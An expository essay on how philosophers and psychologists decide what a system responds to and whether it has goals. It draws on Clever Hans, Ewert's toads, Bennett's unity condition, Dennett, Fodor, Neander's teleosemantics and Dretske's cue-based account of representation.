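# Responding to what a stimulus signifies, and attributing goals to animals, people and learned systems

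## Stimulus, signal and goal: the question and its terms

Animals, people and machines all respond to what reaches their senses or sensors. We ordinarily say that some of them also respond to something further that the stimulus signifies. A driver who sees a ball roll into the road brakes because a child may run after it, and a pupil answers the teacher's question whatever the teacher's accent. Philosophers and psychologists have long tried to say what this further thing is and how to test for it, and the same problem has arisen with trained neural networks. The best-known mistake on the subject concerned Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic for visitors in Berlin in the early twentieth century.

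### What the horse responded to

Hans was a horse who answered questions by tapping his right forefoot. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, believed he had taught Hans to count, add, read, spell and use a calendar, and he convinced several serious people, including a member of the school board. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested this in 1904. In *Clever Hans*, he describes giving the horse the same kinds of problem sometimes with a questioner who knew the answer and sometimes with nobody present who knew it.

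To test reading, Pfungst held up cards with numerals that only the horse could see. Hans tapped the right number in 8% of 49 trials. When the questioner knew the numeral, Hans was right in 98% of 42 trials. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could have known the total. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right. The two men then repeated each sum, this time knowing the answer, and Hans got 29 of 31 right.

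So Hans needed something from the people around him. To find out what, Pfungst fitted the horse with large blinkers. Hans answered correctly in 89% of the 56 trials where he could see the questioner, but in only two of the 35 where he certainly could not. The help was visual, and Pfungst found it by watching von Osten closely. After setting a problem, a questioner leaned forward a little to watch the hoof, and Hans started tapping. When Hans reached the right number, the questioner unknowingly jerked his head up slightly, and Hans stopped.

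Pfungst then made the movements on purpose. These tests are better evidence than the famous percentages, which show only that the horse failed without help. He asked for 13, stayed bent over until the count reached 20, and got 20. He asked for 3 plus 4, stayed still until the count reached 14, and got 14. If he stooped to write a note, Hans began tapping even though no one had asked a question. Later, in the laboratory, Pfungst took the horse's role and tapped while 25 people stood beside him and thought of numbers. All but two of them made the telltale movement, usually by less than a millimetre.

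A person who adds responds to a stimulus, as Hans did, since someone who reads "3 + 4" receives only light on the retina. We therefore can't explain the difference between them just by saying that Hans responded to a stimulus and the person responds to the numbers. Whatever any system does, it does because of its inputs and the state it is already in, and nobody can reach sums, snakes or other people's opinions except through the senses. In what sense, then, can a system respond to anything except its inputs?

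The horse is also a problem for the tempting summary, because even the debunking explanation has him responding to something in the world, an upward movement by the person in front of him, though not to the numbers. The jerk of the head happened in the yard, not on his retina. It was usually a quarter to half a metre away, and the light it sent to his eyes varied with the questioner, the distance and the angle. Pfungst found that Hans stayed accurate out to three and a half metres, and that he also stopped tapping for a raised arm or placard, but never for a sideways movement.

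### The terms, and a toad

Experiments on toads, a simpler animal, help to define the terms. Beginning in the 1960s, the zoologist Jörg-Peter Ewert moved strips of card around common toads and counted how often the toads turned towards them. Ewert, in *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads*, reports that toads turn to a strip and snap at it when it moves along its own long axis, as a worm does. When the same strip moves crosswise to that axis, they stop hunting it. Valdez and Nishikawa (1997), in *Sensory modulation and behavioral choice during feeding in the Australian frog*, describe Ewert's toads as perceiving the crosswise strip as a threat. The toads respond to the direction of movement relative to the strip's long axis, so a horizontal strip counts as wormlike when it moves horizontally but not when it moves up or down.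 Young toads make this distinction as soon as they have changed from tadpoles, before they have caught anything.

The *proximal stimulus* is the energy or data that reaches a system's sensors or input layer. When a toad snaps at a piece of card, the proximal stimulus is the moving pattern of light on its retina. The *distal object* is the thing in the world that causes the proximal stimulus or that the stimulus indicates. Usually the cause and the thing indicated are the same, such as a woodlouse. In Ewert's apparatus they differ, because a strip of card causes a pattern of a kind that normally indicates prey.

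A *cue* is an observable feature that is evidence of something else. The toad's cue is length along the line of movement, with a small width. This is decent evidence of prey, because beetles, worms, woodlice and millipedes all move lengthwise. It is also fallible for reasons unrelated to the use of card. Toads snap at the leading end of a dark strip on a light background, where a real animal's head would be. When the strip is light and the background dark, they snap at the trailing end and mostly miss.

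A *representation* is an internal state that stands for something, guides what the system does, and can be wrong. In the toad, the usual candidate is the activity of certain midbrain cells. *Misrepresentation* happens when a representation occurs but what it stands for is absent, so if the activity of those cells stands for prey, the toad misrepresents the card. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), many philosophers regard the capacity for misrepresentation as essential to genuine representation. If a state stood for whatever set it off, the toad's state would stand for the card as well as for prey, and the toad could never make a mistake.

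Whether this toad has made an error depends on what its state stands for. If the state stands for food, the toad is wrong. If it stands for a small, elongated thing moving lengthwise, the toad is right, because such a thing was there. Garson, in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, points out that both sides of this dispute assume the state is about an object in front of the toad, and disagree only over which property it attributes to that object. The *distality problem* is the problem of justifying this assumption. A worm-shaped patch of light on the retina always comes between the worm and the brain, so we need a reason to say that the state is about the worm and not the patch. Nobody doubts that human perception is about objects, even if we lack a theory of why. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks, a person who saw a chair only as a stream of light would not walk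 over and sit on it.

### Three questions that people run together

Asking whether Hans "really understood" raises at least three questions. What was he responding to? What outcome, if any, was his behaviour directed at? Did he act for a reason? A system can meet the standard for one of these without meeting the standard for the next.

A metal detector beeps over a buried coin. In one sense it responds to the coin, and some philosophers would even say that the beep represents metal. The person holding the detector wants the coin, but the beeping is not directed at any outcome. If nobody digs, the detector does nothing else to get the coin out of the ground.

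A person in an overheated room flushes and sweats, and she would shiver if the room turned cold. These different bodily processes tend towards one result, a steady internal temperature. That result is a *goal* in the minimal sense of an outcome towards which behaviour is directed, which does not require an internal state that represents the outcome. She does not sweat for a reason, however. If she gets up and opens the window because the room is stuffy, she does act for a reason, and she would leave the window shut if she learned that there was smoke outside. A *reason for acting* is a consideration in the light of which an agent does something, as distinct from any cause of its movement. The heat causes both the sweating and the walk to the window, but only the walk depends on what she takes to count in favour of it.

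Pfungst's experiments established what Hans responded to, but they provide much less evidence on the other two questions. Hans may have tapped to earn a carrot, or long drill may have left him with a routine that the lean started and the jerk stopped. Nobody tested this by making carrots worthless to him and checking whether he went on tapping. However, when the blinkers or a bad position cut off his view of the questioner, Hans turned his head, backed up, strained at the reins and, when someone tried to tie him, tore at the lines as he had never done before. These were different ways of getting the same result, a view of the questioner, and they look much more like the pursuit of a goal than the tapping does, so Hans may have had a goal even though he could not do arithmetic.

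### What "acts as if" commits a speaker to

How much we claim in making any of these attributions depends on what it takes to have a belief or a goal, and philosophers disagree about that. *Interpretationism* holds that a system has beliefs and goals if attributing them explains and predicts its behaviour well. Its best-known form is Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting what a thing will do by assuming that it acts on its beliefs to get what it wants. Ryder (2009), in *Problems of representation I*, illustrates it with a thermostat and a Labrador. We can say that the thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees, but we can predict its behaviour just as simply from its design. When an owner calls "Walkies!", we can assume that the dog expects and wants a walk, and so predict that it will get excited, perhaps fetch the lead, and go round the table on the way. Predicting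 this from the dog's physiology would take vastly more information, so the stance is worth using for the dog. On Dennett's view, the dog's behaviour could have a different internal cause each time and the attribution would still be true, because it is the pattern in the behaviour that makes it true.

A stricter view, *realism about representation*, holds that beliefs and goals require particular internal states that do the representing. Whether a system has them is a matter of fact, however well or badly the attribution predicts its behavior. Ryder retells a story of Dennett's that shows how this view differs from interpretationism. People who often play against a certain chess program come to say that it thinks it should get its queen out early, and this helps them predict its moves well. Yet no line of the program gives any value to early queen moves, and the tendency results from all the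 other lines working together. An interpretationist can accept the attribution. A realist looks for a state that represents bringing the queen out, finds none, and treats the sentence as a useful summary (or, at most, allows that the program represents the point implicitly).

Both sides face a difficulty. *The Many Problems of Representation* takes Dennett to hold that there is no fact of the matter about what a system represents, and then asks why the intentional stance predicts people so well if it describes nothing real. On Ryder's reading, the behavioural pattern makes the attribution true, which gives Dennett's view a better answer and also allows an attribution to be false. Realists have to explain what calling the activity of cells a representation adds once a neuroscientist has found the cells that drive the toad's snapping and specified exactly what makes them fire. In *The Elusive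 Role of Normal-Proper Function in Cognitive Science*, Egan judges that it adds very little, and holds that the label has to explain something beyond those two findings before theorists need it.

Interpretationism and realism give different accounts of "as if", a phrase cautious writers often use. Under interpretationism, someone who says that the toad acts as if the card were prey is committed to predictions about what it will do, including in situations no one has tried yet. If the predictions hold up and no simpler description works as well, the "as if" can be dropped, because on this view there is nothing more to taking the card to be prey. For the toad, the simpler description "snaps at short strips moving lengthwise" covers most of the data, so an interpretationist may place it closer to the thermostat than to the Labrador. Under realism, the same sentence describes the toad's behaviour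 and leaves open what internal state produces it. To drop the "as if", a realist needs evidence of an internal state that stands for prey and drives the snap.

On either view, a statement that uses the phrase can be false. "Hans acts as if he can add" was false, though it must have seemed a safe remark to visitors in the courtyard. Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer, and a horse that could add would have kept getting the sums right.

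### Morgan's canon

Comparative psychologists have a rule, known as *Morgan's canon*, for choosing between two explanations that both fit an animal's behavior. C. Lloyd Morgan proposed it in 1894, a decade before Pfungst began his work. The rule is to prefer the explanation that requires the simpler mental capacity. If a horse could produce the taps by watching for a head movement, observers should not credit it with arithmetic. The canon guards against the tendency to read too much thought into behavior. When Hans hesitated over the last tap, people thought he was unsure of his answer. Pfungst traced the hesitation to a signal that came slightly late, when the hoof was already in the air.

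A standard objection to the canon is that it gives no reason to think the simpler capacity is the one at work. Evolution and training do not necessarily produce the simplest mind that could do the job, and an observer who always chooses the lower explanation will underrate every animal that has the higher capacity, which is as much an error as overrating one. It is also unclear how to rank capacities from simple to complex. In Hans's case, the supposedly simpler alternative to arithmetic was detecting tiny movements that almost every human onlooker missed and reacting to them in about a third of a second.

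Morgan himself later conceded part of the point by allowing the higher explanation wherever independent evidence supports it. His concession also suggests a better use for the canon, as a prompt to look for a case where the two explanations predict different things. Pfungst found such a case by holding up a card that only the horse could see.

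## When a goal explains more than a list of triggers

A case that separates two rival explanations is often harder to find for goals than it was for Hans. A list of triggers ("this smell sets off digging, that sound sets off a leap") and a statement of purpose ("it is after food") may both fit everything an animal has done so far. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett worked from the 1960s to the 1990s on when we are entitled to attribute a goal.

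### What it is to have a goal

In *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?*, Bennett (1990) defines an animal as having G as its goal while it is in a condition in which it does whatever it thinks will achieve G. A hungry animal, for example, digs or climbs when it thinks doing so will get it food. Once it has eaten its fill, it is no longer in that condition and no longer has that goal.

The word "thinks" is necessary because no animal does whatever will *in fact* bring it food. Bennett (1983), in *Cognitive ethology*, gives an example: he could decide to feed an animal if and only if it lay down and stood up three times in quick succession. The animal would go hungry because it had no way of knowing this. So the generalization has to concern the facts that the animal has information about. Bennett says that such a fact *registers* on the animal. He deliberately chose a weak word so that it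 would also cover creatures too simple to have beliefs.

On this definition, a goal can explain behaviour because it always rests on a generalization. But every movement also has a physical explanation, and physics and chemistry apply more widely and allow more precision than explanations that refer to food. This raises the question of why we shouldn't always prefer the physical explanation.

Bennett's answer is the unity condition, which he states most exactly in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*. A system x has genuine goals and beliefs only if "some class of x's inputs/outputs falls under a single intentional account" and "does not fall under any one mechanistic generalization". An intentional account names one kind of goal, G, and explains what x did each time by saying that x thought this was the way to get G. A mechanistic generalization links inputs of one sensory kind to movements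 of one motor kind. Bennett expects that there are further requirements for having goals and beliefs.

### The thermostat

We can replace the claim that a thermostat does what it can to keep the room close to 68 degrees with a rule: the switch closes whenever the thermostat's temperature falls to 66 degrees and opens whenever it rises to 70. The rule covers every episode the goal covered. An engineer can also explain why the rule holds without mentioning beliefs, desires or a target of 68. Bennett concludes that the goal description may interest philosophers but is false.

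When Bennett's rule and the goal lead to different predictions, the rule's are more accurate. The rule concerns the temperature of the thermostat itself, so if someone puts a hot lamp next to it, the switch stays open while the room gets cold. If the boiler breaks down, the switch closes at 66 and nothing else happens. A person who wanted the room at 68 would move the lamp or light a fire.

Bennett expects us to react in the same way to some animals. A chameleon flicks out its tongue and catches a fly, and we say that it wanted the fly. Then we learn that one simple mechanism ties the direction of the tongue to the position of the fly. Bennett thinks we would say "Oh, so that's all it was!" and take back the claim that the chameleon wanted the fly. Ewert's toads, with their strips of card, are a similar real case.

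### An animal that looks for food

Imagine a sea creature that waves its tentacles and draws them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. This feeds it, but one stimulus and one movement cover everything it does, so the creature is in the same position as the thermostat.

A land animal might dig at the smell of a rabbit in a burrow, freeze at a rustle in the grass and then leap, climb when it sees eggs in a nest, and swim when it hears ducklings on a pond. Each input is *evidence* that the animal can do something that will get it food, but the smell and the rustle have no physical quality in common. The movements share only that each is likely to lead to food. Digging and swimming use different muscles, or use the same muscles differently, and the animal also uses those muscles to run away and to court a mate. If we leave out the word "food", we have four separate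 rules and no account of why they belong together, whereas we could leave "68 degrees" out of our account of a thermostat and lose nothing.

Whether the inputs belong to one sensory kind depends on the animal's senses, not ours. If all these situations gave off the same faint smell that people cannot detect, and the animal went by that smell, one trigger would cover the inputs. So observers have to vary the conditions. Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, imagines an animal that gives a certain call whenever it sees a clear sky with a black patch near the middle, filling at least 1% of its view. An experimenter can keep the patch and change everything else to see whether the calls continue. She can also look for calls without the patch. If she finds dozens of kinds of stimulus that produce the call, and all they share is that each is evidence of a predator, the list of triggers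 is a poor explanation.

In this example the animal always makes the same call, and only the stimuli vary. Bennett came to accept that as enough, partly because of a criticism from the philosopher Christopher Peacocke. In the reverse case, an animal would always get the same smell but would run, climb or dig as the occasion required. Bennett calls that magic, since the animal would have no way of knowing which movement to make.

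We can also use the goal to predict things that the physical account does not easily predict. Bennett imagines a predator closing in on an animal, and a physiologist who knows the state of the animal's brain almost perfectly. The physiologist predicts that the animal will go towards a tree and make roughly climbing movements. But the animal may fall just short of the tree or hold on too loosely, so the physiologist can't say whether it will do anything that improves its chances of escape. Someone who knows only that the animal wants to escape can predict that it will do something that improves its chances, but not whether it will climb, swim or lie still.

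Bennett later found a gap in his own account. Suppose that Joe hates about forty cities, each for a different reason, and that by coincidence they are exactly the cities he knows that have a ward system of government. It is true that he hates every city he knows with a ward system, but this gives us no reason to expect him to hate the next one he visits. It might also be a coincidence that an animal's various behaviors all get it food, and then "it wants food" would explain nothing. Evolution can rule this out, because if the mechanisms behind those behaviors evolved *because* they brought in food, the animal probably has others that we have not seen. Learning can rule it out too, since an animal that repeats whatever has fed it will have picked up more methods than we have seen. Either way, if we have seen the animal run, swim and climb for food, we have some reason to expect it to dig for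 food as well.

### Bennett's quarrel with Dennett

Dennett also thinks that goals pick out patterns that a purely physical description leaves out. In *True Believers*, he imagines Martians who can predict every finger movement a stockbroker makes while dialing to order 500 shares. If they do not see that countless other movements would have placed the same order, he argues, they have missed a real pattern.

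The two philosophers disagree about the thermostat. Dennett first considers a lectern, which we could describe as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilized world and wanting to stay there. He dismisses this description because we already knew that the lectern would stay put, so it doesn't improve our predictions. He accepts this kind of description for the thermostat, as the simplest case. He then imagines giving the thermostat an eye that can pick out shivering occupants, enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg in December is cold, and the ability to shop around for fuel. As it gains connections to the world, it becomes harder to treat it as a controller for anything except the temperature of a room. Dennett sees "no magic moment" at which it starts to have real representations.

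Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, complains that this leaves the attribution without a proper justification. Dennett sometimes says that we use goals because we don't know the chemistry, which is a weak excuse. Often he writes as though we may choose how to look at a thing. Yet he also says that a much too simple mechanical explanation, once confirmed, counts against attributing beliefs and desires. Bennett thinks that Dennett is relying on the unity condition here without admitting it. If Dennett adopted the condition explicitly, he could stop attributing beliefs to thermostats, and his critics would stop thinking he lets us attribute beliefs to anything we like.

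Dennett (1993) objects in his reply, *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, that what one theorist calls a unifying concept another may call shorthand for "a mere disjunction of tropisms", a list of automatic reactions. In his view, no system, human or otherwise, responds perfectly to what is appropriate, though some come closer than others, much as no bearing is quite frictionless.

Dennett can strengthen this reply by using Bennett's own concessions. Bennett allows that the unity condition is a matter of degree, and that two or three mechanical generalizations might still explain behavior better than one goal. If nobody can say how many generalizations are too many, the thermostat seems to lie on the same scale as the dog and its owner, as Dennett claimed. Bennett rightly answers that a thing can fall off the bottom of a scale. A man with no hair is bald, even though we can't say how many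 hairs a man must lose to be bald. Likewise, the thermostat has only one mechanism, so it is not a borderline case.

The remaining dispute is fairly small, and concerns whether "the thermostat wants the room at 68" is false or just unnecessary. In *Jonathan Bennett's Rationality*, Dennett quotes his own earlier verdict that he and Bennett were "doing the same thing", but he adds one complaint. Some gazelles leap high in the air when a predator chases them, and predators tend to leave those gazelles alone. Dennett's explanation is that a lion would be rational to conclude that such a fit gazelle is hard to catch, although neither animal needs to understand this. He thinks Bennett would have to give up this explanation if a simple trigger set off the leap. But the explanation is about why gazelles came to leap, so Bennett could accept it and still deny that the gazelle leaps in order to tell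 the lion anything.

Bennett's version is useful to someone studying animals because it specifies which discovery would overturn an attribution of goals. The philosopher Donald Davidson took him to mean that an animal would lose its goals once we found the mechanism. Bennett replied that what matters is whether a single mechanism exists, not whether anyone knows about it. If one does, attributing goals to the animal is wrong even before anyone discovers the mechanism.

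### Counting mechanisms

Whether a system meets the condition depends on how many mechanisms it has, and that number seems to depend on how we describe them. Described in fine detail, the thermostat has two rules, one for closing the switch and one for opening it, and the chameleon has hundreds, because its tongue goes to a different place for each position of the fly. Described broadly, the food-seeker has only one mechanism, its nervous system. If we could choose the description freely, we could make any system pass or fail the condition.

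Bennett deals with over-fine descriptions in his footnotes by counting rules that differ only in the settings of a few parameters as one, because a single adjustable mechanism could keep them all true. The chameleon therefore has one rule that covers flies on both the left and the right. Bennett's definition of a mechanistic generalization excludes the broad description "whatever reaches the nervous system", because that is not a sensory kind. Processes inside one skull don't have to form one mechanism, since, as he notes, two mechanisms can share most of their matter.

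Combining many rules in one program does not make them a single mechanism by Bennett's standard. Suppose an engineer replaces the food-seeker's brain with a computer whose program consists of ten thousand lines of the form "if the input is this, make that movement". Storing these rules together does not give the inputs a quality in common.

A short program is a harder case. Suppose an animal's program works out how much food each possible movement would bring and picks the one that would bring the most. One procedure then produces everything the animal does. If that meant the animal had no goal, it would be disqualified for having the very machinery that a realist about representation hopes to find. Bennett can avoid this result because his condition is about kinds of input and kinds of movement, not the number of steps between them. The procedure is short only when described in terms of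 food. A rule from light and sound to muscle contractions would have to include everything involved in recognizing food, so it would be very long. Bennett even suggests that thinking and wanting may also require the inner routes to overlap.

This condition still depends heavily on the word "kind". A critic could invent a word for the property of being on the list of inputs, and then claim that the inputs have something in common, but the definition of that word would be as long as the list. So it seems best to treat the condition as a comparison between the length of the description that mentions food and the length of the shortest one in terms of sensory qualities and muscle movements. How much shorter the first description is will be a matter of degree and will depend somewhat on the vocabulary we allow, so careful people may disagree about the chameleon, but they should agree about the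 thermostat.

### Fodor and the crumpled shirt

The philosopher Jerry Fodor drew the line in a different place in "Why Paramecia Don't Have Mental Representations" (1986). Silvers (1989), in *Representational Capacity, Intentional Ascription, and the Slippery Slope*, describes the objection Fodor wanted to answer, which is that if we explain what people do by their mental representations, nothing stops us from explaining simpler and simpler things the same way, until we reach paper clips.

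Fodor's answer relies on *nomic* properties, which are properties that figure in a law of nature, such as temperature, acidity and the brightness of light. A paramecium, a single-celled pond creature, responds only to nomic properties. People also respond selectively to properties that figure in no law, such as being a crumpled shirt. Because this property figures in no law, nobody can build a simple detector for it as one can for heat. A person has to pick up edges, shading and colour, and then infer from these, and from what she knows about shirts, that the thing on the floor is a crumpled shirt. Fodor held that this ability distinguishes creatures that have mental representations from those that don't.

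Like Bennett, Fodor looks for responses to things that share no simple physical quality. But he asks only what property the creature responds to, so a creature that sorts shirts could meet his criterion without having any goal.

Silvers argues that counterexamples leave Fodor's case inconclusive. A more basic objection is that the criterion is circular. A coin slot accepts quarters, but being a quarter figures in no law of nature, since it depends on what a government and its mint have done. Fodor therefore has to say that the slot responds only to weight and diameter. But the woman who spots the shirt responds to edges and shading in just the same sense, and on Fodor's own account we could explain what she does by tracing the effects of those alone. To say that she responds to the shirt, while the slot responds only to weight and diameter, we must already know that she represents the shirt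 and that the slot does not represent the quarter, which is what the criterion was supposed to tell us.

One way to avoid the circularity is to ask whether a short list of physical properties covers all the responses. It does for the coin slot, which also accepts a worthless disc of the right size and weight. But no short list covers crumpled shirts, which can be silk or nylon, white or striped, on the floor or in a photograph. This test is more or less Bennett's unity condition, applied to recognizing things instead of pursuing them, so Fodor's laws of nature are no longer needed.

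### Seeking what is not there

The *missing-object problem* arises when an animal pursues something that doesn't exist. Suppose a cat waits beside a mouse hole after all the mice have died. We tend to think of pursuit as a relation between the pursuer and the thing pursued, but here there is no mouse for the cat to be related to. Yet we can't say that the cat is waiting for nothing, either.

It causes trouble for the account of purpose in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943). The paper defines a goal as a final condition in which the behaving thing reaches a definite correlation, in space or time, with another object or event. It holds that all purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback, in which signals from the goal restrain movements that would otherwise overshoot it. Feedback explains well how the paper's example, a target-seeking torpedo, stays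 on course when its target moves. It also suggests why some movements go wrong. When a patient with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement, tries to lift a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. A machine that overcorrects behaves in the same way.

When the hole is empty, however, no signals come from a mouse, and the cat can't reach a correlation with a mouse that doesn't exist. Rosenblueth and colleagues accept that a frog may snap at a fly too quickly to correct its aim, but even then a fly sets off the movement.

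Feedback theorists can respond by putting the target inside the system. When the boiler fails, the room isn't at 68 degrees, but the thermostat still has its setting, and there is still a gap between that setting and the actual temperature. Yin's *Restoring Purpose in Behavior* defends an account in which organisms are collections of negative feedback systems that control their own perceptual inputs. On this kind of view, the cat could be trying to bring about certain sights, smells and tastes, and it can try to do so even if there is no mouse. But then a perfect imitation of a mouse would give the cat everything it was after, whereas we would say the cat had been fooled. To say that it wants the mouse and not the sensations, we need to solve the distality problem.

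Other accounts identify goals by persistence and plasticity. A persistent animal keeps trying until it gets the result, and a plastic one finds another route when something blocks the usual one. An animal can show both even if the object it is looking for doesn't exist. The cat does so if it tries the other end of the burrow and comes back in the morning. But a marble in a bowl also shows both, because it rolls back to the bottom from whichever side we push it. The unity condition excludes the marble, because one rule about slopes and gravity covers all its movements. A worse problem is that when a search fails, we can't tell from persistence and plasticity what the search was for. The cat would behave the same way at the burrow whether it wanted a mouse, a meal or something small to chase.

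Bennett allows for failed attempts with what he calls a comparison set. For a given piece of behaviour, the set contains the situations that are relevantly similar to the animal's own, given its senses, and in which it can get food. The animal is seeking food if it moves in a way that would be likely to bring it food if it were in one of those situations. By this test the cat at the empty hole is seeking food, because cats do get food by waiting at holes like this one. The cat seeks a certain kind of outcome, so no particular mouse has to exist.

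Bennett looks at the rest of an animal's behaviour to find out what it is after. Suppose a creature snaps up flies, and sometimes a fly-sized piece of bark that the wind blows past. As with the toad and the card, whether the bark is a mistake depends on whether the creature is after flies or anything small and dark. If it has other ways of catching flies, and ignores every other chance to eat bark, then it is after flies. Dennett would ask instead whether natural selection favoured the snapping because it caught flies. Bennett replies that the creature's other behaviour can settle the question without any evolutionary history. But his method depends heavily on which situations count as "relevantly similar", and Dennett doubts that anyone could spell that out in practice.

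The comparison set also has to contain some successes. For centuries, alchemists persistently tried many ways to obtain the philosopher's stone, which was supposed to turn base metals into gold. But no situation has ever existed in which they could have produced it, so the comparison set is empty. The stone was still their goal, because they had an idea of it and worked to bring about what the idea described. An account of goals that covers the alchemists therefore has to include an internal state that represents the outcome.

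## How an internal state comes to track a distant thing

If the cat at the empty hole wants a mouse, and not just certain sights and smells, something in the cat has to stand for mice. On the simplest account, an internal state stands for whatever reliably causes it. Garson uses Fodor's name for this, the crude causal theory, and says that nobody accepts it. Its main fault still matters because more careful theories have trouble avoiding it.

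This fault is called the distality problem. The state in a toad's midbrain varies with the presence of worms, but it varies more closely with the worm-shaped patch of light on the retina. A strip of card produces much the same patch when no worm is present, and a worm hidden under a leaf produces no patch, so the toad does not respond to it. If a state is about whatever it varies with most closely, the toad's state is about the patch rather than the worm.

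The dispute over which property the toad's state attributes to its object is separate. Artiga illustrates the difference with dragonflies in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*. Certain neurons in a dragonfly fire only when a target of the right size crosses the right part of its view, and the resulting pursuit succeeds about 95% of the time. To say whether the neurons' activity is about a mosquito or the light coming from it, we have to decide how far back along the causal chain to look. Once we have picked a point on the chain, we can still ask whether the activity is about something black, something nutritious or a mosquito.

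### The toad's T5(2) cells

The toad's state is the firing of its T5(2) cells, which lie in the optic tectum, a part of the midbrain that contains several maps of the visual field. According to Egan's summary of the evidence, three kinds of cell carry signals about moving things from the retina to the relevant parts of the brain, but none responds only to the things the toad hunts. The T5(2) cells come much closer to doing so, and when they fire, the toad turns towards the target without any further processing. Each cell covers its own part of the visual field, so the firing also depends on where the target is.

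Collier (2018), in *Seeing Past Causes*, describes Ewert's reconstruction of the circuit. One group of cells excites the T5(2) cells and another group, called TH3, inhibits them. The balance between the two makes the T5(2) cells fire for things that are shaped like a worm and move like one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that frogs with damage to the thalamus, a region next to the midbrain, try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs. Loss of the inhibition may explain this behavior.

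The cells fire for a piece of cardboard that moves lengthwise, but not for food that lacks the right shape and movement. Balthazar, in *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*, follows the philosopher Karen Neander in concluding that the cells respond to shape and movement rather than food value. According to Collier, the cells also fire for the red earthworm *Eisenia foetida*, which toads find distasteful. These results help to show which property the state attributes to its object, but they cannot settle the distality problem, because in every test the object produced a patch on the retina before any cells fired.

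### Neander's asymmetry

Neander thought that biology could justify saying that the state is about the worm. Her theory is a form of *teleosemantics*, the view that what a representation is about depends on biological function. On the usual definition, a mechanism's function is whatever earlier mechanisms of its type did that led natural selection to favour them. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive, so pumping is the heart's function. A damaged heart has the same function even if it can no longer pump.

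Neander proposed that a perceptual state is about worms if the system that produces it has the function of producing it in response to worms. "Worm" is shorthand here, since she thought the exact content was a small, elongated thing moving lengthwise. The state can then occur in error, because a system can fail to perform its function, as a heart can.

However, toads respond to worms by responding to worm-shaped patches of light. Neander accepted that if natural selection favours a system for doing one thing by doing another, the system has the function of doing both. So she needed a rule for choosing between the patch and the worm. In her sense of "information", an effect carries information about its cause, but a cause carries none about its effect. Her rule picks whichever of the two the other carries information about, which is the worm, because it causes the patch. The Stanford Encyclopedia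 of Philosophy explains the asymmetry in terms of means and ends. Responding to patches was a means of responding to worms, but not vice versa.

This gives the right answer for the worm, but the rule always favours the more distant cause, so it can pick one that is too distant. *Perceiving the World Outside* (Schulte 2018) offers a different theory, partly because of a thought experiment that Garson retells. In it, some insects turn red when they eat potassium, and toads that need potassium have evolved to snap at the red ones. Since the potassium causes the redness, the redness carries information about the potassium. Neander's rule therefore implies that the toad's visual state is about potassium, although she held that perception represents the surface features of things, not what is hidden inside them.

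### Several cues for one state

Fred Dretske had already suggested another solution in 1986. He began with bacteria that contain tiny magnets and cannot tolerate oxygen. In the northern hemisphere the Earth's magnetic field slopes downwards to the north, so the magnets guide the bacteria down into sediment with little oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria may swim up and die. The magnets have made a mistake if their function is to indicate oxygen-free sediment. But they guide the bacteria there by indicating the direction of the local magnetic field. If that is their function, they worked correctly, because the bar magnet changed the local field. Dretske concluded that such creatures have, in words that Garson quotes, "no clear and unambiguous capacity for misrepresentation".

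Dretske thought that an animal is in a better position if it has several ways of detecting the same thing. Suppose a kangaroo rat has an internal state, R, that makes it leap away, and three cues for a rattlesnake: a coiled outline, a rattle and a track in the sand. Each cue occurs with probability 0.8 when a snake is present and 0.1 when none is. The cues are independent in both situations, and R occurs whenever the rat detects at least two of them.

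When there is a snake, the probability that exactly two cues occur is 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.384, and the probability that all three occur is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, so R occurs 89.6% of the time. When there is no snake, these probabilities are 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.027 and 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, so R occurs 2.8% of the time. R therefore misses fewer snakes than any one cue would and gives fewer false alarms. R can't be about the rattle alone, since the outline and the track can produce it when there is no rattle, and the same is true of each of the other cues. Dretske suggested that R must be about the snake, the one thing that all these signs indicate.

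But R occurs exactly when at least two of the three cues occur, a far better match than it has with snakes. Suppose the rat meets a snake on 100 of 10,000 occasions. R will occur on about 90 of those occasions and on about 277 of the other 9,900, so about three out of four alarms will be false. Going by correlations alone, we would have to say that R is about "two of the three cues". Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, found a similar difficulty across a class of theories that explain content by probabilities alone. They examined eight basic theories and 240 combinations of them. Some could exclude unwanted either-or contents and some could assign content beyond the proximal stimulus, but none could do both.

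Dretske saw this problem too, and answered that some animals keep learning new cues. Suppose the rat moves to a place where the snakes seldom rattle, and it learns to use their smell, which is just as reliable as the rattle was. R now occurs when the rat detects two out of the outline, the track and the smell. It still occurs in 89.6% of cases with a snake and 2.8% of cases without one, but "two out of the outline, the rattle and the track" no longer describes when it occurs. If the rat can keep replacing and adding cues, "snake" will fit R about equally well throughout the rat's life, but no fixed list of cues will.

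At any one moment, some list of cues still fits R perfectly. Dretske's answer was that only a content that stays constant over time counts, which sounds arbitrary. Garson thinks that Dretske put the point badly and that functions give a better reason to reject the list. Kangaroo rats share a mechanism whose function is to produce R in response to whatever cues learning has recruited, but they share none whose function is to produce R in response to this rat's present list.

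That is an improvement, but a critic can say that "whatever cues learning has recruited" also describes proximal stimuli. Garson needs to say that the mechanism recruits smells *because* they go with snakes. Yet the rat can learn that a smell goes with snakes only if something else, such as the outline or a bite, indicates that a snake is there, and these cues also reach the rat through its senses. So open-ended learning rules out every fixed list of proximal stimuli, but it does not by itself show that R is about the snake. Slater, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, likewise argues that Dretske's appeal to learning does not establish that misrepresentation is possible.

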